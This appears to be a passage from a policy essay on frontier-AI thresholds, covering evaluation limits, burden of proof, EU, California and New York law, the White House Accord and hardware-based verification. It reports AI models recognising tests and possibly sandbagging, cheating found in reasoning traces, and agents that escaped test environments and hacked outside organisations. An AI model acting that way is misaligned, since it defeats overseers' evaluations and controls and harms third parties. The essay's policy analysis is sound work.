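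Models are still weaker at work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR, whose staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks may show what still keeps AI from running research on its own, but someone has to grade the answers by hand, and experts may disagree. METR therefore finds that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

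Testers may also fail to draw out everything a model can do, a problem known as weak elicitation. On questions about unusual biology, Opus 4 scored 45% on average, but 81% if Anthropic counted the best of 30 answers to each question. The company thought the average was fairer because an attacker could not tell which answer was right. That is reasonable for a novice, but the average understates the help an expert who could check the answers would get. Removing a model's safeguards for testing does not guarantee its best performance either. On one virology exercise, the final versions of Claude with safeguards scored higher than the versions Anthropic tested without them.

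A model can become more capable after training ends, because users build better tools around it or let it work for longer, which helped models in AISI's simulated cyberattack. A reassuring test result can therefore go out of date even if the model has not changed.

Some models can also recognize that they are being tested, and may then behave better than usual or deliberately perform badly to hide an ability. METR looked for this when it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning and found many cases of cheating, but METR concluded that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about the model, which made METR more confident in its results. Reviewing a model's written reasoning works only as long as that reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

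Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists related limitations. Models might be better at acting covertly and might recognize tests more often than the company believes. They might also gain dangerous abilities suddenly as they grow.

### When the results arrive after the model

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that models now improve from week to week, while large studies of harmful uplift can take months. It suggests using past studies to predict the uplift from a new model's scores on ordinary benchmarks:

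U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Here U is the predicted uplift, each B is a benchmark score, and each β is the change in uplift per point on that benchmark in earlier studies. For example, if the uplift multiple has risen by 0.3 for every 10 points on a biology benchmark, the predicted multiple would be about 0.6 higher for a model that scores 20 points above the last one. A developer could make this estimate in a day. But the prediction stops rising once the benchmarks are saturated, and it could miss an ability that earlier models lacked.

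Even a fast test comes too late for internal risks if the developer runs it only before public release. Anthropic's August report covers its models up to 15 July 2026. On that date, the company was using its most capable model only internally. It had a review process before internal deployment, but outsiders usually learn about such models later, if at all. However, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally.

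METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's August report about misaligned models. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low. A year earlier, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had called it "very low, but not fully negligible".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

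Jurkovic and colleagues based this fairly brief review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. Their main reason for agreeing with the company will weaken as models become more capable. If the risk is low because models lack certain abilities, someone has to notice when they gain them, and METR is running out of tests for those abilities.

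### False alarms and missed crossings

No test near a threshold will be right every time, so developers have to choose which mistake to make more often. Imagine 100 models close to a threshold, ten of which have crossed it. One test catches 90% of those ten and wrongly flags 20% of the other 90. On average, it misses one model and raises 18 false alarms. A more cautious test catches 99% of the ten but wrongly flags half of the other 90, so on average it misses 0.1 models and raises 45 false alarms.

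The cautious test prevents 0.9 missed crossings but adds 27 false alarms. It is the better choice if a missed crossing does more than 30 times as much harm, on average, as a false alarm. If a false alarm only adds a filter that inconveniences some biologists, the cautious test is easy to justify. If a false alarm halts a company's work at a cost of $10 billion, the average missed crossing would have to do more than $300 billion in harm. That average includes the many missed crossings that do no harm because nobody misuses the model.

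A developer can also withdraw a false alarm, but it may be unable to undo the harm from a missed crossing. If a company discovers after release that its hosted model helps attackers, it can still block the dangerous requests. It cannot do this if it has published the weights or thieves have copied them, and the mistake may be impossible to correct if the model has escaped human control. The case for accepting many false alarms is therefore strongest when the weights might be published or stolen, or when the model might escape human control.

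### Who has to prove what

A policy can favor caution by requiring the developer to prove that its model is below the threshold, rather than requiring critics to prove that it is above, as Anthropic's policy did in May 2025. If the burden of proof had been on critics, Anthropic could have pointed out that 2.53 is less than 2.8 and released Opus 4 with its old safeguards.

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is unclear, but it does not make the evidence clearer. For example, when METR reviewed the February report on Opus 4.6, it thought the conclusion was right but the proof inadequate. A strict regulator would have kept a probably harmless model off the market, while a lenient one would have accepted a flawed survey and given Anthropic little reason to do better next time.

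The problem is worse for loss of control. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make structured claims about this risk that an auditor could verify. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only show that the model learned in training to do well on them. If nobody can produce the proof a strict rule requires, the rule amounts to a halt unless reviewers give in to the pressure Westover expects them to face.

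Placing the burden of proof on the developer therefore moves much of the problem to whoever judges the proof. This is still an improvement because the developer has the model, data and money to run better tests, and the rule gives it a reason to run them. That could produce much better evidence about misuse, where uplift studies are possible.

The judge also needs to see that evidence, and companies in a race have a reason to keep it from everyone else. METR quotes Anthropic as saying that it redacted confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers" from the study of its research. Other developers and the public then have to rely on the judge's account of what the evidence showed.

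## Can thresholds be enforced on companies and states?

Enforcing a threshold involves three separate tasks: finding out what a developer is doing, having the authority to stop it, and reaching developers and governments that the rule does not bind. An auditor may see all the evidence, conclude that a model has crossed a threshold and still be unable to stop its developer. Even if the developer stops, a rival abroad may carry on with a similar model. By December 2026, several laws required developers to disclose more about their models, but few gave anyone clear authority to stop a model, and no agreement bound both the United States and China to a limit on AI capability.

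### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties to developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. According to guidance from the European Commission, the EU's executive body, the rules cover any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so a developer would have to give up its European customers to escape the Act.

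Developers judge for themselves whether a model above 10²⁵ operations is too dangerous to release, mostly by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the Code as the default way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that companies using the Code define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, and decide in advance which tiers they will accept. Deciding in advance prevents a company from raising its tolerance just before a release, but the company can still choose a lenient limit at the outset.

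Signatories must use these limits to decide whether to keep developing and using a model and whether to release it, according to the copy of the Code in *AI Act Documents*. Before they put the model on the market, they must also report on its risks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules (BCLP, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*). *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)* records that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic agreed to sign in July 2025, but Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does.

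The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million. Under *Article 93* of the Act (European Commission), officials can ask a developer to add safeguards if an evaluation raises serious concern about a risk to the EU as a whole. They can also ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are formally requests, but a developer that refuses one risks a fine, which could reach $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

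The Commission can therefore overrule a developer's judgment about what is safe to sell. But the measures listed in Article 93 do not include stopping a training run, and a developer that withdrew a model from sale might still use it internally.

The AI Office also needs enough staff to use its powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July. If five developers each released a major model every two months, the unit would have 30 models a year to evaluate. If the staff did nothing else, they would have a little over one person-year for each model.

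The first big test of these powers may concern incidents in summer 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked other organizations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission may open formal investigations of both companies in December or January. So far, the Commission has only requested information, and it is still assessing the replies.

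The Commission's case may be difficult because the Act exempts research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, which happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Act doesn't cover them, the Commission could take a dangerous model off the market but would have little say over what the developer did with it before release.

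Officials may not hear about every incident either. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. One possible reason is that the duty to report depends on the definition of a serious incident, which is unclear in scope. LawAI favors reading the duty more broadly and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

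### What California and New York can punish

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must also report serious incidents to the state and regularly send it a summary of the risks from models they use internally, which gives California some information about models the public has never seen. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, covers much the same companies and takes effect in January 2027.

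Both laws let each developer decide what probability of catastrophe is acceptable. The state can then punish a company for breaking its own rules, which gives legal force only to promises the company has made. Anterola and colleagues cite METR's 2025 count of 12 published company policies, of which nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. A company without such a condition has none to violate, and a company with one can revise it if it explains why.

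Neither law lets officials block training or release. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. New York can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so the bad publicity from a violation would probably worry it more than the fine.

### The White House Accord

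The United States has no comparable federal law. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The framework for these reviews was confidential, so developers could not tell what their rivals had to show. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the framework.

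After the summer's incidents, the administration turned to the companies themselves. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Gan describes its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what each company's models can do and whether they behave as intended
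- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the company's board that oversees the results

On 3 December the White House published the first deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Each must have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have its board committee review compliance by the same date. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls should keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", as they did in the summer.

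All of this is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding". The accord contains no penalties and names no capability at which a company must stop. Companies set their own minimum standards, auditors have no deadline for finishing, and Gan points out that nobody has to publish the auditors' findings. A company could keep its word by hiring an auditor on 31 December and giving it a narrow task.

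Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". It could become more than that, because its text allows for later laws, and auditors who already knew the companies could begin enforcing a legal threshold sooner than new auditors could.

| | Who comes under it | Who decides how much risk is acceptable | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | The developer, but the Commission can overrule it | The Commission can have a model withdrawn from the market, but has no express power to stop training |
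| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | The developer | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same companies, from January 2027 | The developer | Nobody |
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | The developer | Nobody |

### Evaluators inside the company

An ordinary auditor depends heavily on what the company chooses to hand over. Amodei proposes instead that outside evaluators have lasting access to a company, much as its employees do. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. For example, they might notice that engineers had trained a model on questions resembling its safety tests. Someone who tested only the finished model would see a good score and might not know why.

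Embedded evaluators are the best available answer to the objection that companies can hide what they do, because the evaluators could learn about a dangerous model months before its release. Anthropic has started working with some, but the arrangement is voluntary, so a company that disliked an evaluator's findings could end it. Amodei cites the government supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent, but banks cannot remove those supervisors.

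A law could give AI evaluators similar protection. It could require every frontier developer to admit them, as Amodei wants, and forbid companies to dismiss them for unwelcome findings. It could also require evaluators to tell a regulator when a model crosses a threshold, and specify who sees the evidence. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* says companies have no legal duty to disclose most of the information that would help outsiders follow the automation of AI research. It generally favors publication but accepts that some sensitive details may be suitable only for the US government. Sharing those details only with a regulator could let it check the evidence behind a finding without exposing a company's research to rivals.

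### Giving government the power to block

If an evaluator finds that a model is dangerous, someone still needs the authority to stop it. In June, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview had shown how good models were becoming at hacking, Amodei wrote that the transparency laws Anthropic had supported were not enough. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the release of unsafe models should be "blocked or reversed", as with cars, airplanes or drugs. His November principles would extend this authority to training.

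Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* words this more loosely, asking that the government be able to "block or deter" dangerous deployments. The difference matters because deterrence may only mean a penalty after people are hurt, whereas a government that blocks a model acts beforehand.

The power to block a model also depends on what happens if officials miss their deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed American framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal agency, to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the agency missed its deadline. If companies produced 30 models a year and CAISI could evaluate only ten, the other 20 would be released without a completed evaluation.

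If developers instead had to wait for approval, those 20 models would be held back even if all were harmless, and companies would press the agency to hurry. More staff would help under either rule. The Institute for Security and Technology also thinks that as long as there are only about five frontier developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

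A law would be more predictable than the export controls that the White House used in June to shut down two of Anthropic's models. It could name the agency in charge, the capabilities that justify a block, the evidence required and a way to appeal. This would also address Anthropic's worry about giving regulators too much power.

### When rivals agree to slow down

Companies could try to agree on a limit among themselves while they wait for a law. Suppose the leading American developers agreed not to use any new model for research until 60 days after training. Their customers would get better products later than otherwise. Antitrust law restricts such agreements because rivals can use them to avoid competing, and they might call an agreement a safety measure whether or not it is one. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination on pacing are "legally challenging" and would need government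 support.

Some agreements between rivals are legal. Gan cites US Justice Department guidance under which officials judge some joint research ventures and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. A shared test for dangerous capabilities would probably be easy to defend under this rule. An agreement to delay better models would be harder to defend, and safety could not justify an agreement on prices. Gan would separate pacing and safety standards from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. Even the accord, whose signatories promise to meet regularly to set standards, may raise antitrust concerns.

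A legal limit on speed would largely solve this problem, because companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with their rivals. It would also bind companies that refused to join a deal. Alternatively, Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law and have an agency approve each one. That might be quicker, but established companies could write terms that suited them, so the agency would have to watch for this.

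### What governments have offered each other

Domestic law cannot make a foreign government restrain its own developers. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" between governments during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

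The main advantage of Britain's G20 proposal is that it would include both leading AI powers, neither of which signed the Paris Declaration in November. But Britain has not proposed a capability threshold at which countries would have to stop their developers, and G20 declarations are not legally binding. Business Quarter reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law. Britain may therefore be asking other countries to accept checks that it does not yet require at home.

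The United States and China have taken a smaller step together, toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House announced the step around a state visit in September, and Amodei welcomes it in a footnote to his November essay. If an American company's AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese hospital, officials could use the hotline to explain that the attack was an accident before China retaliated. Neither country would learn from the hotline how capable the other's unreleased models were. But officials would have to agree on which incidents to report, and an agreement on thresholds would need similar shared definitions.

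### What inspectors could count

Governments that agreed on a limit could best check that others were keeping it by monitoring hardware, because AI training needs large numbers of specialized chips, and large data centers use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. The table shows how long facilities of different sizes would take to perform 10²⁶ operations at full speed, assuming that each H100 chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, uses about 1.4 kilowatts. The last column also assumes that the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year.

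| H100 chips | Electricity use | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time to reach the same capability two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 12 days | 1.3 days |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | Nearly 4 months | 13 days |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 3.2 years | About 4 months |

The largest facility uses as much electricity as roughly 100,000 American homes, so satellites and power companies' records would reveal it. The smallest could fit in a warehouse. A secret training run there would at first take more than three years, too slow to matter much, but two years of improvements in methods would cut that to about four months. An agreement based on hardware would therefore need a limit that fell over time, or inspectors with the right to search ever smaller sites.

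Finding a data center is easier than knowing what people do in it. If inspectors visited the largest facility once a month, its owner could finish a forbidden 12-day training run between visits and return to serving customers. To detect this, inspectors would need continuous records of how the chips were used, but those records might reveal commercial or military secrets. Inspectors could look for the constant exchange of data among thousands of chips that large training runs usually require. This would work less well for reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its training producing answers, as it does when serving customers.

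None of this would reveal how capable a model was. For that, inspectors would have to test it, and a government might refuse to let a rival examine its best model.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already does something similar for nuclear material. Its inspectors count uranium and plutonium at the sites countries declare, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody removes any. The agency assumes that a bomb needs about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, so inspectors know roughly how much missing material would be a concern. AI is harder to control this way because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given capability. If the uranium needed for a bomb also fell threefold each year, less than one kilogram would be enough after three years. A finished model is easier to smuggle, too, because a thief could carry a copy on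 a portable drive and inspectors who counted every chip would find none missing.

After the Gulf War in 1991, IAEA inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons program while the agency visited only declared sites. The agency then sought wider rights to visit other sites, and an AI agreement would need such rights from the start. The agency also cannot punish violators. It can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. If either of them broke an AI agreement, the other's main response would be to impose its own sanctions or resume the race.

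### Developers and models outside the rule

A company might try to escape a national limit by training its models abroad. EU rules would still apply if it offered those models to European customers, but not if it used them only for its own research outside the EU. A limit on training would therefore have to apply where the data centers are. Moving a 140-megawatt data center is slow and expensive because the company needs a new building and power supply as well as chips. This gives governments more influence over AI companies than over businesses that can move by changing an address, as long as the few countries able to host such facilities adopt similar rules.

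Open models are harder to control, because even the Commission cannot recall a model once its weights are public. The best response is to test such models before publication and hold them to the stricter threshold that Raman and colleagues propose, but this works only in countries that enforce it. If a Chinese company published a similar model three months later, Western governments would have gained only three months to prepare. They could then forbid cloud companies to run the model for suspicious customers, but could not stop someone from running it on private hardware.

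A government may also abandon its own rule. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that set the first American compute threshold. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarizes a White House proposal, not yet enacted, to override state AI laws. If Congress enacted it, the California and New York laws could lose much of their force. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU postponed some of the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and others until August 2028, but did not delay the start of enforcement for frontier models.

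A law is harder to reverse than an executive order because the legislature has to vote again. Rules are also harder to undo when several jurisdictions have them. If Congress overrode California's law, companies that sell models in Europe would still have to assess those models' risks for the European Commission. They could avoid this by releasing a model only in the United States, but they would lose European revenue. An international agreement could require a country to give, say, a year's notice before withdrawing. A determined government could still leave, but its rivals would have a year to persuade it to stay or to prepare for a renewed race.
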